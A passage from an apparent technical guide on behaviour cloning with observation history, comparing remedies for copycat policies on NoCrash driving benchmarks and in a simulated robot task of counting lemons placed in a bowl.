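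Three runs are also too few to detect most of the differences that matter here. With the same spread, an engineer would need about seven runs of each method for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 10 points. If seven runs of each method aren't feasible, it's better to compare two promising methods properly than six methods with one run each.

### A car in dense traffic

The published NoCrash results can illustrate this procedure for a car with a camera and a speedometer. The policy cloned with history has a lower held-out loss than the single-frame policy but completes fewer drives, so it is probably copying its previous action. The single-frame policy with measured speed is already the better choice.

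Adding the history back with keyframe weighting doesn't measurably increase the number of completed drives, although collisions in 100 drives fall from about 48 to 43 and the three runs vary much less. An engineer should look at the remaining failures before deciding whether to keep the history. A single frame doesn't show that the car ahead is slowing down. In one test drive illustrated by Wen and colleagues, history cloning sped into a slow-moving car, while the weighted policy slowed down in time. The weighted history is the better choice if failures like that are common, but if most failures have other causes, the single frame is preferable because it is simpler.

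In the 2022 tests, single-frame cloning without a speed reading completed only about one drive in ten, so the policy needs its history. Weighting is still the easiest next step, and the failures that remain afterward can guide the choice of network.

| Method | Completed | Timeouts | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| History cloning | 34.1 | 36.1 | 30.2 |
| Keyframe weighting | 41.9 | 24.8 | 33.9 |
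| Priming | 49.3 | 12.0 | 39.4 |
| Residual action prediction | 52.0 | 23.3 | 25.0 |

Priming is the more promising design if the weighted policy mostly gets stuck, while residual action prediction is more promising if it mostly hits things. The poor results at KAIST are a reason to test residual action prediction against history cloning on the team's own recordings before building anything around it.

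Before accepting a policy, an engineer should score how it handles traffic lights as well as how many drives it completes, because NoCrash doesn't score traffic lights directly. In the tests by Chuang and colleagues, the policy trained with keyframe weighting made only 42.1% of its junction crossings on green, and even the one trained with residual action prediction made a third of its crossings without a green light. None of the policies compared here is close to being safe on a public road. The engineer should then use DAgger or practice in a simulator on the situations where the policy still fails.

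### A robot that has to count

In one simulated task in *BPP*, a robot has to put two lemons in a red bowl and then press a button. A lemon disappears from view once it's in the bowl, so the robot has to remember how many it has placed.

The frozen-history test would be misleading here. Replacing the earlier frames with copies of the current one would erase the evidence of the first lemon, so even a good policy should change its decision. An engineer can instead train a probe to predict the number of lemons from the policy's features, then compare the probe's error on expert recordings and on the robot's own runs. If the error is much larger on the robot's own runs, the policy has learned to track the number of lemons in a way that works only for expert histories.

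Single-frame cloning can't solve the task from the camera alone, and measured speed wouldn't help. But a scale under the bowl could show how many lemons it contains, just as the speedometer shows the car's speed, and the policy might then not need any history. If the robot has to work without a scale, the engineer should check that the observation history reaches back to the first drop. If it doesn't, no remedy for copying can supply the missing information.

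If the policy already predicts actions in blocks, the engineer can next train it to predict longer blocks with little extra effort, while the robot still carries out only a few actions before observing again. This helped on the password task in *BPP*. A higher rate of correct button presses and a smaller gap between the two probe errors would together show that the policy is using its history better.

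Keyframe weighting is easy to add and would probably emphasize the moments when the gripper opens or the arm turns towards the button. But it can't add histories missing from the demonstrations, such as one in which the robot drops a lemon on the table and has to pick it up again. The penalties on past-action information are poorly suited to this task because extending them to older actions could remove the memory of the first drop. Priming and residual action prediction help little with the count because their direct pathway sees only the current frame, in which the lemons are already hidden.

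For this robot, selecting history frames is therefore a better next step than changing the features. The policy would receive one frame for each lemon that lands in the bowl, however many grasps it missed in between. This requires a detector that recognizes the event quickly and reliably. If the robot still miscounts when it receives the correct frames, a better detector won't solve the problem, and the engineer should collect corrections from the robot's own failures.

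The final test should include trials in which someone moves a lemon just before the grasp, so the robot misses and has to try again. It should also include a few pauses of several seconds, because a policy can appear to count when it has only learned how long the expert usually takes.
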